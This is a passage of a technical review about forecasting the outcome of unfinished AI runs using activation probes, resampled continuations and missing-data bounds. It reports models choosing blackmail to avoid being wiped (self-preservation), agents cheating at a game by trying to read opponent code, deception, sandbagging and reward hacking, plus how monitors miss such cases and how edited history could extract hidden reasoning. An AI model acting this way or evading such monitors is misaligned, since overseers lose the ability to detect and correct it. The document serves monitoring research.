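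When the probe used only the latest token, its output moved by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its average AUROC was 0.72. Pooling, which combines the readings from all tokens so far, worked much better. Keeping the highest value of each internal feature raised the average AUROC to 0.925, and averaging the values raised it to 0.913. Three language models that judged the reasoning text scored between 0.66 and 0.88, depending on the judge and the model under test. One judge was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is much newer than GPT-4.1, so the advantage of probes on this kind of task does not depend on outdated text monitors.

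Some of this success may come from recognizing harmful content rather than detecting what the model is about to do. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also trained probes without collecting any responses from the model. They put texts from an existing dataset into a template that asked whether the content was harmful, and used the dataset's labels as the training targets. For Qwen3-14B, such a probe reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.97 for one trained on the model's responses.

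The hardest cases are those where the reasoning looks safe but the response is harmful. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the probes caught only about 40% of cases where the reasoning and the response disagreed. Evaluators most need a probe in these cases, because a text monitor is likely to fail there.

The researchers then trained a second classifier on the shape of the curve, using features such as its average, trend and final value. They tried 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In the 34 where the plain probe had an AUROC below 0.70, the second classifier added 21.7 points on average. For harmful responses, the most useful features described where the curve settled at the end of the reasoning. In an unfinished trace the curve may not have settled, and a classifier trained on complete traces would have to treat the value at the cut as the final value. Accuracy on harmful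 responses improved gradually as the classifier received more of the trace.

### Predicting whether the answer will be correct

Researchers can check mathematics answers automatically, so correctness is a convenient test of whether activations reveal the outcome in advance. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) used probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations, to predict whether two small models would solve a problem. The probes made each prediction before the model had written anything. The data was balanced so that guessing would be right half the time. Across three datasets and both models, the probes were right 60% to 76.4% of the time, and they were always more accurate than BERT, a text classifier that saw only the prompt.

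Seeing more of the solution did not always make the probe more accurate. On one set of algebra problems, its accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 60% before the solution began to 69.4% at the end, but on Olympiad problems it stayed near 76%. For Mistral-7B on the algebra problems, BERT was slightly more accurate than the probe from 60% to 90% of the way through. Afzal and colleagues stopped all solutions at 512 tokens, and Llama's Olympiad solutions averaged about 400, so some solutions counted as failures may have been cut off before they were finished.

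Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, probed longer traces, in which a model may state several answers before it finishes. At each stated answer, the probe estimated the probability that the answer was correct. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the MATH dataset, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84 and an expected calibration error of 0.03. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the observed share of correct answers, so a score of 0.8 meant the answer had roughly an 80% chance of being correct. The researchers also tried stopping the reasoning as soon as the score passed 0.85. This cut token use by about 24%, with accuracy of 88.2%, compared with 88.6% without early stopping.

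The probe could also predict the next stated answer partway through a stretch of reasoning. Its accuracy peaked at 79%. It was 14 points lower when the model had written a tenth of the stretch, and 10 points lower at the halfway mark. That answer may not be the final one, however, because the model can still change it.

Later work has found a smaller advantage for probes over text. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with a classifier that used eleven simple features of the trace, including sentence length and how often the model backtracked. On hard mathematics problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, while the text classifier's was 0.78 and 0.77 respectively. The difference was statistically reliable but smaller than the 0.05 margin the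 researchers had set in advance.

### Recognizing the prompt or reading the run

Someone judging an unfinished run needs to know where that particular run was heading. But most tests pool runs from many prompts, so a high score may reflect which prompts usually end badly.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. In one example, an agent solved one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that scores every run by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, but only 0.50 within either task, because all runs of the same task get the same score.

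On real collections of agent runs, a predictor that used only task difficulty reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.945. Among runs of the same task by the same model, early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55. Probes on activations were also weak early on, though predictions improved later in the run. These results are for predicting task failure, and harm might be easier to predict. Still, the high scores on refusal benchmarks are pooled across prompts, so they don't measure how well a probe can distinguish two runs of the same prompt.

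Tests on agents' choices fit this pattern. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used probes to predict whether a model would call a tool. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes had an AUROC above 0.90 for two models on two benchmarks. Those benchmarks mix requests that fit an available tool with requests that do not, so a probe could do well by detecting whether a tool fits the request. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested decisions within the same family of cases, using a model that could act or abstain. There the AUROC was 0.64 to 0.68 through three quarters of the reasoning, no better than a text classifier, and rose to 0.976 only at the end. The models and tasks differ, but an evaluator with a half-finished trace could have forecast the decision well in the first study and hardly at all in the second.

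In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a simple probe identified GPT-OSS-20B's next move in a navigation task 45.5% of the time using activations from before the reasoning, and 50.6% of the time using activations from after it. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The probe's accuracy fell quickly as the sequence of moves to predict grew longer.

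### Cause, and new kinds of prompt

A probe finds patterns in activations that correlate with an outcome but may not have caused it, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge about their own results. Researchers can test for causation by changing the activations and seeing whether the behavior changes. Esakkiraja and colleagues took the average activations before tool calls, subtracted the average before other responses, and added or subtracted the difference while the model ran. At the strongest setting in thinking mode, this flipped 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. Vectors from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. In one case, the model was asked to play a song but was given a tool that could only set the volume. The unaltered model explained that it could not play music, while the altered one set the volume to 100.

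A forecaster can rely on a correlation as long as it holds, but it may break when the prompts change. Zhang and colleagues' probes transferred well between two mathematics datasets, but a probe trained on one of them, GSM8K, had an AUROC of only 0.56 on logic puzzles. A probe trained on the puzzles had a calibration error of 0.19 on MATH, compared with 0.03 for a probe trained on MATH. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that a harmfulness probe's score for Gemma 4 12B fell from 0.86 on its own test set to 0.31 on another, meaning it ranked harmless responses above harmful ones most of the time. Retraining only the second classifier on curves from the new dataset raised the score to 0.93, so the information was still there, but recovering it required labeled examples from the new setting.

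Deception raises the same problem, because researchers usually have to create the examples. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), probes on two Llama models had AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 on a mixture of deceptive responses. When the researchers separated the responses, the probes scored 0.90 or higher on lies the models had been told to tell, but only 0.53 to 0.72 on spontaneous lies, which are the kind safety evaluations are mostly meant to catch. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reviews evidence that deception probes have relied on negation, style and how probable a text is. It also describes tests in which activation-based detectors performed much worse on reasoning models that researchers had verified were denying things they believed, while a monitor that read the reasoning still performed well.

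Other results are more encouraging. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes trained on one kind of falsehood detected another, politically motivated falsehoods, with AUROCs of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. The probes reached only 0.63 on a model that sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, in mathematics. All of these deception tests concern statements the model has already made, so even a perfect score would not show that a probe can predict a lie from a trace that ends before the lie.

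A probe with a high AUROC can also miss most deceptive runs when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. In Zhang, Yan and colleagues' *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false reports by agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 7 of 37 deceptive runs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of neutral turns.

A probe needs the model's activations, which outside evaluators of closed models usually cannot get. The AgentDecept team replayed transcripts from Google's Gemini through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model. This works without Gemini's weights, but the activations come from GLM-4.7-Flash processing the transcript, so they cannot contain anything that Gemini computed but did not write. Even with access, a new model usually needs its own probe. *Did you lie?* (2026), a comparison of lie detectors, trained its probes separately for each model.

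### What the labels measure

Take a group of prefixes that look the same to a probe, and let *q* be the share labeled harmful. If the probe gives them all the probability *p*, the average loss that logistic regression tries to minimize is

−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*),

which is lowest when *p* = *q*. With enough data, then, even single yes-or-no labels can teach a probe a probability. But *q* depends on how the researcher obtained the outcomes. In the earlier example of the agent and its log, a perfect probe trained on forced answers would report 0.55, and more data of the same kind would not bring it closer to the natural-finish rate of 0.30.

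Chan and colleagues' labels are forced answers, since they cut the reasoning at each sentence and made the model respond. Their predictions about later responses partly share this limitation, because the complete traces also had fixed token budgets. For s1.1-7B on StrongReject, traces averaged 33 sentences with a budget of 500 tokens, 64 with 1,000, 126 with 2,000 and 239 with 4,000. The length nearly doubled each time the budget did, so the budget probably determined where most traces ended. The experiment therefore shows that activations can predict how a model will respond when its reasoning ends at a set point, but it does not measure how well they predict the response when the model finishes reasoning on its own.

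The answer a model gives when interrupted can differ a great deal from the one it gives when allowed to continue. Afzal and colleagues interrupted Llama-3.1-8B halfway through each of 100 Olympiad problems and asked for a very short answer. The two answers matched in only 28 cases.

Even probes that read the same activations can rank traces in opposite orders. Subhnil and colleagues continued wrong solutions from many points, usually 8 or 16 times per point, to find where a correct answer was still possible. Some traces became hopeless at a particular step, while others remained recoverable to the end. A probe trained on whether the final answer was correct scored a hopeless trace above a recoverable one 76% of the time. A probe trained partly on the continuations' success rates did so 40% of the time. The two probes also differed in other training details, so the labels may not explain the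 whole reversal.

A researcher who wants a probe to predict natural finishes should use those finishes as its labels. One run per prefix is enough in principle, but a prefix with a 30% chance of harm is then labeled either 0 or 1, so the probe needs many examples to average out the noise. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) resamples many times to label the training data, then trains a forecaster to estimate the same statistics from a single trace. Most of the computation for resampling is therefore done for training.

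Runs that never finish have no natural label. Zhang and colleagues discarded every example that exceeded their 30,000-token limit. A probe trained this way learns only from runs that finished, so an evaluator who uses it on runs that hit the limit has to assume that they behave like the finished ones.

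## The view that only continuing the trace many times gives an answer

Text monitors and probes predict how a model would continue from the cut. An evaluator who can run the model can instead let it continue and see what it does. One continuation is only one sample from the distribution, so the evaluator has to resample many times. Macar and colleagues argue that nobody can understand a reasoning model from one trace. Tests of monitors and probes also depend on resampling, since Ivanova and colleagues used it to label the prefixes in their testbed.

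### How to run and count the continuations

The evaluator has the model continue the same unfinished trace *N* times, with the original settings and a new random seed each time. Each run continues until the model finishes reasoning and answers or acts. A judge, often another language model, labels each outcome, and the evaluator reports the share that are harmful, with an uncertainty interval.

Small departures from the original run can change the distribution. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026), a study of overthinking, reused the original tokens of each prefix instead of converting them to text and back. That conversion can split the same words into different tokens, which may change how the model continues. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026), which ran 16 continuations per prefix, kept the temperature and other sampling settings the same throughout.

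If *k* of *N* continuations end in harm, the estimate and its 95% margin are

p̂ = *k* ÷ *N*, plus or minus about 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) ÷ *N*).

If 30 of 100 runs end harmfully, the estimate is 30%, with a margin of error of 9 percentage points. Halving that margin would take 400 runs.

The formula fails if no run ends in harm, because the margin is then zero. The evaluator can instead work out which harm rates are still plausible. A model with harm rate *p* has probability (1 − *p*)^*N* of completing *N* runs without harm. At a rate of 5.8%, it would complete 50 runs without harm about 5% of the time, so a result of 0 in 50 still allows a rate near 6%. The highest plausible rate is roughly 3 ÷ *N*. For small samples, the Wilson interval is more reliable than the simple margin. *Conserved Verdicts* used it with eight continuations per prefix. If none of eight runs ends in harm, the interval's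 upper limit is 32%.

These intervals cover only the random variation between runs. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless endings will report about two harmful runs in 100 even if the model never does harm. Some continuations may also hit a limit before they finish. If 30 of 100 end in harm, 60 end harmlessly and 10 never finish, the harmful share of the sample could be from 30% to 40%. *Conserved Verdicts* forced an answer whenever a continuation ended without one. This gives every continuation an answer, but it mixes natural finishes with forced answers.

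### From forking tokens to thought anchors

The method grew out of research on single tokens. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) went through answers by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 one token at a time. At each position they tried every token the model gave at least a 5% probability, and ran 30 continuations from each. They were looking for forking tokens, where a different choice leads to a very different outcome.

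In one trace, the model had to identify an actress from her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, when the model began to write "Mia Sara" and the wrong answer became almost certain. In a problem about electricity use, the most likely final answer depended on a seemingly trivial choice between an opening parenthesis and the word "by". The researchers' statistical test found at least one abrupt change in 63% of traces on a letter puzzle, 27% on grade-school mathematics and none on a coin-flip puzzle.

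On some tasks, then, adding one token to a prefix can greatly change the forecast. An evaluator who deletes the half-finished last sentence of a fragment may delete the token that changes the forecast.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied sentences instead of tokens. They chose ten difficult mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace, and ran 100 continuations from every sentence. To measure a sentence's importance, they compared the final answers when the model wrote that sentence with the final answers when it wrote one with a different meaning instead. The sentences with the most influence were those in which the model made a plan, or expressed doubt and backtracked. Calculations had less influence, possibly because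 earlier sentences had already determined which calculations the model would do.

Such curves look jagged when each point is estimated from few samples. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, ran up to 1,000 continuations per position to check how much of the jaggedness was real. Most of it was sampling noise, which shrank with the square root of the number of samples, as statistical theory predicts. With enough samples, the outcome probabilities stayed flat or drifted slowly over long stretches and changed sharply at only a few forks.

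### Which sentences lead to blackmail

*Thought Branches*, the 2025 paper by Macar and colleagues, applied the method to a model's decision to blackmail someone. In a scenario that Lynch and colleagues devised, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's email. Alex learns that the chief technology officer, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair and will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. that day. The researchers tested four open models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-R1. For each model, they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and ran 100 continuations from every sentence. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the responses into six categories, ranging from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

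Simply removing a sentence can understate its importance, because the model may write the same thing again a few lines later. The researchers therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea stopped coming back, and called the number of rounds this took the sentence's *resilience*. They then measured importance using only continuations in which the idea never returned. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outcomes without the sentence and the outcomes with it:

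D = Σ p(outcome without) × log[p(outcome without) ÷ p(outcome with)].

It is zero if the sentence makes no difference.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance, measured as a divergence, was only about 0.001 to 0.003. For a choice between two equally likely outcomes, a divergence of 0.003 (with natural logarithms) corresponds to a shift of about four percentage points. Planning sentences, such as a proposal to email Kyle and threaten to expose the affair, were harder to remove, but removing them completely had large effects. When the researchers did not account for ideas that came back, all types of sentence looked about equally important.

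Suppose a trace breaks off just after the model writes that its survival comes first. These results suggest that the risk of blackmail was probably about the same one sentence earlier, even though the sentence looks like a turning point. The run may still be dangerous. If 60 of 100 continuations from just before the sentence ended in blackmail, about 60 of 100 from just after it probably will too, and if only five did, about five probably will. Importance measures how much a sentence *changes* the risk, but someone judging an unfinished run needs to know the level of risk given the whole prefix.

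A sentence can also predict an outcome without causing it. In the hiring experiment, "Therefore, the answer is no" was followed by a final no 99% of the time, but the sentence itself had almost no effect because the earlier text had already led to that answer. A reader who flags an alarming sentence may be right about how the run ends even if the sentence changed nothing.

The blackmail results come from one scenario and from traces that all ended in blackmail, so they do not show how often a survival statement precedes blackmail in general. Macar and colleagues describe their self-preservation result as a null finding. They do not rule out that something like a survival motive operates inside the network independently of such statements.

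### Text the model would have written itself

Text is *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have produced it from what came before, and *off-policy* if the model probably would not have written it there, such as a sentence written by a researcher or copied from another context. This matters for resampling because a continuation is informative only if the model continues the prefix as it would continue its own text.

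Macar and colleagues compared off-policy and on-policy sentences by inserting ones that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concerns. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, came from another model, or came from the same model in a different trace. To get on-policy sentences, the researchers resampled at the chosen point and picked a sentence with the intended meaning from the model's output. Off-policy sentences changed the blackmail rate little on average. On-policy sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and some eliminated blackmail.

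The reason may be that the model ignored on-policy sentences less often. In the text just after an insertion, it carried on as if nothing had happened after 11.4% of the on-policy sentences, compared with 24.5% to 27.6% of the others. In slides on the study, Macar and colleagues propose that the model treats foreign text as "not me" or "not relevant", then ignores or corrects it. However, the immediate difference was modest, with the model changing its plan after 67.4% of on-policy sentences and 62.0% to 64.7% of the rest. On mathematics problems, the model ignored 32.3% of on-policy sentences and 9.2% of handwritten ones, so it does not always ignore handwritten text more often.

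An evaluator should leave the fragment exactly as the model wrote it when continuing it. Summarizing it, correcting it or adding a sentence such as "I was about to decide" makes part of the prefix off-policy. Giving the fragment to a different model makes all of it off-policy, and the continuations then show what that second model would do with reasoning it didn't write.

### Influence that builds up gradually

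Macar and colleagues' experiment with unmentioned hints shows how a decision can form without any obvious turning point. They took one trace from each of 40 questions on which the hint had raised a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model's share of hinted answers by more than 10 points, then pasted longer and longer pieces of each trace under its question with the hint removed.

The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the pasted piece grew, with no jump at any one sentence. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often with the hint in the prompt, which suggests that it reconsidered less often. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning": the hint slightly biases many small choices about which facts to recall and when to reconsider.

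A reader may not find a sentence in such a trace where the model goes wrong. Resampling does not depend on finding one, because the continuations reflect the combined effect of everything written so far. But the pasted traces measure only the hint's influence through the text. Someone judging a real unfinished run has to leave the hint in the prompt, where it can keep influencing the model after the cut.

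### Agents and their environments

Gerson and Aditya extended resampling to agents in a January 2026 research report. The agents played tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board against a strong opponent, and could give up points for a hint or cheat by tampering with the game. For each action in a run, the researchers ran 20 continuations from just after the action and 20 from just before it, where the agent could choose differently. They compared how often the agent took a hint rather than cheated in the two sets.

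In two runs where OpenAI's o3 had cheated, the most influential action was an attempt to read the opponent's source code. The attempt failed and gave o3 no information, but continuations that included it ended in cheating more often. In two runs where o3 had taken a hint, starting the practice game without trying to read the code made o3 more likely to take the hint. The same analysis of three GPT-5 runs found no clear pattern. With 20 runs, the margin of error at even odds is 22 percentage points, so the method could have missed small or moderate effects.

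An agent's next step depends on what its tools return, so the evaluator has to restore the environment as well as the text. Once a new run takes a different action, the old tool results soon stop being valid. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the option a web agent had first chosen and ran the agent again. One step later, the new run picked the same page element as the original only 28% of the time, and the two pages had a word overlap of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. *ToolPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for judging agents' steps, includes a simpler kind of resampling that draws one alternative action without updating the environment. This method cannot capture errors that build up over several steps.

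Dreadnode's *Resampling & Replay*, the guide to a tool called AgentLens, describes an experimental replay mode that resets an agent's files to an earlier turn and lets the agent continue from there with working tools. The reset does not undo network requests or other changes outside the working folder, such as a sent email, so the method works best if the whole environment is a sandbox that the evaluator can copy. The evaluator also has to save snapshots during every run, before knowing which runs will be cut off.

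An evaluator who restores the environment to estimate what an agent would have done must also let the agent choose any next action, including the most obvious one. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for tool-using agents, saves a snapshot with each branch point but starts the new branch with an intervention, such as asking a person for approval, so it tests what would have prevented harm. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a training method for software agents, tries alternatives at up to four uncertain decisions per run but excludes the action the agent took.

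### Models that outsiders cannot continue

Outside evaluators of closed models usually can't see the raw reasoning or continue it from the middle. They can send back the encrypted "thinking blocks" that record Claude's reasoning in earlier turns, but Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes new restrictions on this. The service now checks whether the instructions, tools or messages before a block have changed, and by default returns an error if they have. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since August 31, 2026 on several other models. It is meant to prevent distillation, which is training another model on Claude's outputs. Without it, a user could edit the conversation before a block to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning.

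An evaluator can still resample a whole turn, since this means sending back the same history. Using a transcript from someone else's account is riskier because, on four current Claude models, the service drops thinking blocks from an unlinked account and continues without an error. An evaluator could collect 100 continuations without noticing that the earlier reasoning was missing from the model's input. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the service also drops blocks when a conversation moves to a model that cannot read them, although a developer can ask for a report of what it dropped.

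Gerson and Aditya worked around the lack of access by resampling complete actions. If a run breaks off in the middle of a thought, this means going back to the last complete action and having the model think again. This estimates the risk after that action, which may differ from the risk after the fragment. Suppose 10% of continuations from the last action end in harm, but the model had since written a plan that raised the risk to 70%. Resampling from the action would still give an estimate of 10%. A developer that has saved the tokens can avoid this problem, so it is due to limited access rather than a flaw in the method itself.

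### The cost, and how to reduce it

Macar and colleagues say the main limitation of resampling is how much computation it requires, and they consider it better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model in real time. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so generating 100 continuations from every sentence would take roughly 30 million tokens per trace.

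Judging an unfinished run takes much less sampling, because the trace only has to be continued from the point where it was cut off. If the model needs another 2,000 tokens to finish, 100 continuations take 200,000 tokens. At $20 per million, the price of output from Claude Opus 5.5, this would cost $4. If an agent needs another 50,000 tokens, 100 continuations would cost $100, plus the cost of input and tools. For 200 such runs, the total would be at least $20,000.

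An evaluator can save money by giving more continuations to the runs that are hard to judge. *RESCUE* (2026), which tests alarms for robots, starts with four continuations per checkpoint and goes up to 16 if the result is close to its threshold. It uses a deliberately low estimate of the chance of success, so that a few lucky runs do not make a situation look recoverable. A safety evaluator would need a deliberately high estimate of the chance of harm. If the goal is an average over many traces, each trace needs few continuations. In the hiring experiment, Macar and colleagues ran one continuation per sentence but covered 500 traces for each version of a résumé.

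Nearby positions in the same trace can also help. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues pooled results from neighboring sentences, except across points where the outcome changed sharply. For a small reasoning model, five continuations per sentence with pooling gave an estimate about as accurate as 25 without it. The gain almost disappeared at 100 continuations, and pooling did slightly worse than the raw counts around the largest forks. In tests on two questions, the method's 90% intervals contained the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time. The last sentence of an unfinished trace also has neighbors only before it, so pooling could hide a change there.

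### Rare outcomes

If harm follows a prefix 1% of the time, 100 continuations have a 63% chance of including a harmful one. Reaching a 95% chance takes 299 continuations, or about 3,000 if the harm rate is one in 1,000. A few continuations without an outcome are therefore weak evidence that it cannot happen. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) looked at groups of attempts in which every attempt that used a tool had failed. Keeping the prefix of a failed attempt and resampling its tool call produced a success in about 15% of the groups.

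Combining continuations from many prefixes gives a tighter upper limit on the rate of harm, but only on the average across those prefixes. If 50 continuations from each of 200 prefixes produce no harm in 10,000 runs, the average rate is probably below 0.03%. One prefix could still have a 5% risk. If the other 199 had none, the average would be 0.025%, and 50 continuations of the risky prefix would show no harm about 8% of the time.

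Importance sampling is an alternative for rare events. The evaluator draws continuations *y* from a modified process *q* that produces harm more often, then corrects for the modification by weighting each harmful one by how likely the original model *p* was to write it:

p̂(harm) = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ *p*(*y*) ÷ *q*(*y*), summed over the harmful continuations.

EleutherAI, a research group, used importance sampling to look for early signs of reward hacking during training. It fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits and used the copy's reasoning as prefixes for the original. Early in training, the method underestimated the absolute rate of exploits by orders of magnitude, so a low estimate from it is poor evidence that a prefix is safe.

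### What this particular run would have done

An incident investigator may want to know whether *this* run would have leaked a file. A 30% leak rate across continuations does not settle that, but a replay from the saved random seed would. Without the seed, more continuations would only make the estimate of the leak rate more precise.

Fixing the randomness in sampling can show how a finished run depended on its prompt. One way to sample a token is to add random noise to the logarithm of each token's probability and pick the token with the highest total. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* builds on this procedure, known as the Gumbel-Max model, to work out what a model would have written if an earlier token had been different and the noise had stayed the same. An unfinished run, however, has no noise to reuse beyond the cut.

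The objection matters most when the outcome is close to even. If 97 of 100 continuations end in a leak, the 95% interval for the leak rate is 92% to 99%, and an investigator can say with some confidence that this run would have leaked the file too.

Evaluators can check such forecasts on finished runs, because their endings are known. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts finished traces partway through and regenerates the rest. The original answer comes back more often if it was correct, so continuations match the real ending better for some kinds of run than for others. A safety evaluator could cut finished runs at similar points and compare the forecasts with what happened. If the forecasts are accurate, about 30% of the prefixes with an estimated risk of about 30% should have ended in harm.

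## The view that an unfinished run is missing data

A monitor's verdict, a probe's score and a batch of continuations are all estimates of an ending that nobody observed. Statisticians use the term *missing data* for results that a study meant to record but didn't. On this view, the evaluator should leave the outcome of an unfinished run blank, then work out how much the blanks could change the final harm rate. If an evaluator reads a half-written plan to delete a log and records the outcome as "harmful", later readers of the results cannot tell that the entry is a prediction rather than an observation.

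The evaluator can still use the prefix. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) treats a language model's predictions as extra information that can narrow the range of possible answers, not as substitutes for the missing outcomes.

### One set of runs, four harm rates

Suppose an evaluator runs model A 200 times. It finishes 160 runs, of which 8 end in harm, and hits the token limit in the other 40. Model B finishes all 200 of its runs and does harm in 10, or 5%. Which model is safer depends on how the evaluator scores the 40 cut-off runs:

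| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B | Safer model | Share of the 40 runs taken to be harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count cut-off runs as safe | 4% | 5% | A | 0% |
| Drop them | 5% | 5% | Tie | 5% |
| Continue them many times | 10% | 5% | B | 30% |
| Count them as harmful | 24% | 5% | B | 100% |
| Report bounds | 4% to 24% | 5% | Undecided | 0% to 100% |

The third row supposes that the evaluator resamples all 40 runs and finds an average probability of harm of 0.30. That adds 12 expected harmful runs to the 8 observed ones. In general, if *q* is the share of cut-off runs that would have ended in harm,

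harm rate = (8 + 40*q*) ÷ 200.

The models are equally safe if *q* is 5%, meaning that two of the 40 runs would have ended in harm. If more than two would have, model B is safer.

The lowest figure, 4%, is the share of runs in which Model A did harm within the token limit. It is the right estimate for a company that will deploy the model with the same limit, as long as a cut-off run has no effect on anyone. The highest figure, 24%, is the share of runs that were either harmful or unfinished. Neither figure estimates how often the model would do harm if it always finished.

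The harsh rule has a precedent in trials of treatments for smoking, where researchers often assume that anyone who fails to report back is smoking. Jackson, White and colleagues (2014), in *A general method for handling missing binary outcome data*, estimate that about 80% of trial reports make this assumption. They note that "smoking or missing" is a valid outcome that needs no assumption, but doctors have little interest in it because people benefit from quitting whether or not they report it.

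Forensic science has often used the lenient rule. In tests of how accurately examiners match fingerprints or bullets, researchers usually count "inconclusive" as correct. Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*, found that error rates reported as low as 0.4% could be at least 8.4% after adjusting for unanswered items, and over 28% if inconclusive answers also counted as missing. Many of the inconclusive items did have an answer. In a study of palm prints, when one examiner called a comparison inconclusive, another reached a decision on it 61% of the time.

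### Bounds that assume nothing about the missing runs

The economist Charles Manski developed the modern theory of worst-case bounds. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, starts from the law of total probability, which for model A gives

P(harm) = P(harm | finished) × P(finished) + P(harm | cut off) × P(cut off).

The evaluator can estimate every term on the right except P(harm | cut off), which could be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in those two values gives

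P(harm | finished) × P(finished) ≤ P(harm) ≤ P(harm | finished) × P(finished) + P(cut off).

For model A the lower bound is 0.05 × 0.80 = 4% and the upper bound is 4% + 20% = 24%. The difference between them always equals the cut-off rate.

More runs of the same kind do not bring model A's bounds of 4% and 24% closer together. With 200 runs, random variation widens the range to roughly 2% to 30%. With 2,000 runs in the same proportions, the range would be about 3% to 26%. It can only become narrower than 4% to 24% if a smaller share of runs hit the limit or the evaluator learns how the unfinished runs would have ended.

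Bounds can also expose a bad scoring rule. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-120B 8,640 decision problems, and it hit the token limit on 185. Its accuracy was 83.46% with the cut-off answers counted as wrong, 85.29% with them dropped, and 85.60% with them counted as right. The problems came in groups of six, and the researchers also measured how often the model got all six right. Counting every missing answer as right gave 36.53%, the highest possible rate for the full set, but dropping the incomplete groups gave 38.73%. That rate was too high because 120 of the 144 dropped groups were known failures, in which the model had finished another problem and got it wrong.

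Evaluators can easily make the same mistake with agents. If an agent has already leaked a file when it hits the limit, the evaluator should count the run as harmful, whatever the agent would have done next.

### Why the outcome is missing

In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when an analyst can ignore the process that made data missing. Statisticians now use his work to distinguish three cases. Let *Y* be the outcome of a run, let *X* be what the evaluator knows about every run, such as its task, and let *R* = 0 if the run is cut off.

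Data are *missing completely at random* if the chance of a cut-off has nothing to do with the run:

P(*R* = 0 | *Y*, *X*) = P(*R* = 0).

A server failure that stops every fifth run would be an example. Dropping the lost runs then costs precision but causes no bias.

Data are *missing at random* if the chance of a cut-off depends only on things the evaluator knows:

P(*R* = 0 | *Y*, *X*) = P(*R* = 0 | *X*).

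The condition requires only that, among runs of the same task, the cut-off ones would have ended in harm as often as the finished ones. The name is misleading because, across all tasks, the cut-off runs can still differ greatly from the rest. For example, runs of hard tasks might hit the limit more often and also lead to more harm.

Data are *missing not at random* if, among runs with the same *X*, the chance of being missing still depends on the outcome. This would happen if, on the same task, a model wrote more when it was tempted to cheat. *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014) gives a medical example. A doctor is more likely to weigh a patient who looks overweight, so even among patients of the same age and medical history, those with no recorded weight are probably lighter.

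An evaluator can rule out the first case by checking whether cut-offs are more common for some tasks or conditions. *AMEL* (2026), a study of language models as judges, checked 5,965 responses that had no readable verdict and found them unevenly spread across the experimental conditions. But Carpenter and Smuk (2021) explain in *Missing data* that no test on the recorded data can settle whether data are missing at random or not at random, because that would require the missing values.

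Researchers can sometimes recover missing data. Jackson and colleagues cite a smoking trial in which the researchers telephoned participants who had missed appointments and reported that all of them had gone back to smoking. Continuing an unfinished trace is a similar follow-up, and an evaluator with the saved prefix and access to the model can do it for every cut-off run.

Some traces without an answer are not missing data. Twist and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model and found that up to 78.9% of its responses to GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, ended inside the reasoning block. None had reached the generation limit; the model had stopped by itself. A higher limit would not have produced an answer, so the evaluator has seen how those runs ended and should record "no answer" as a separate outcome.

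### Why cut-off runs are unlikely to be typical

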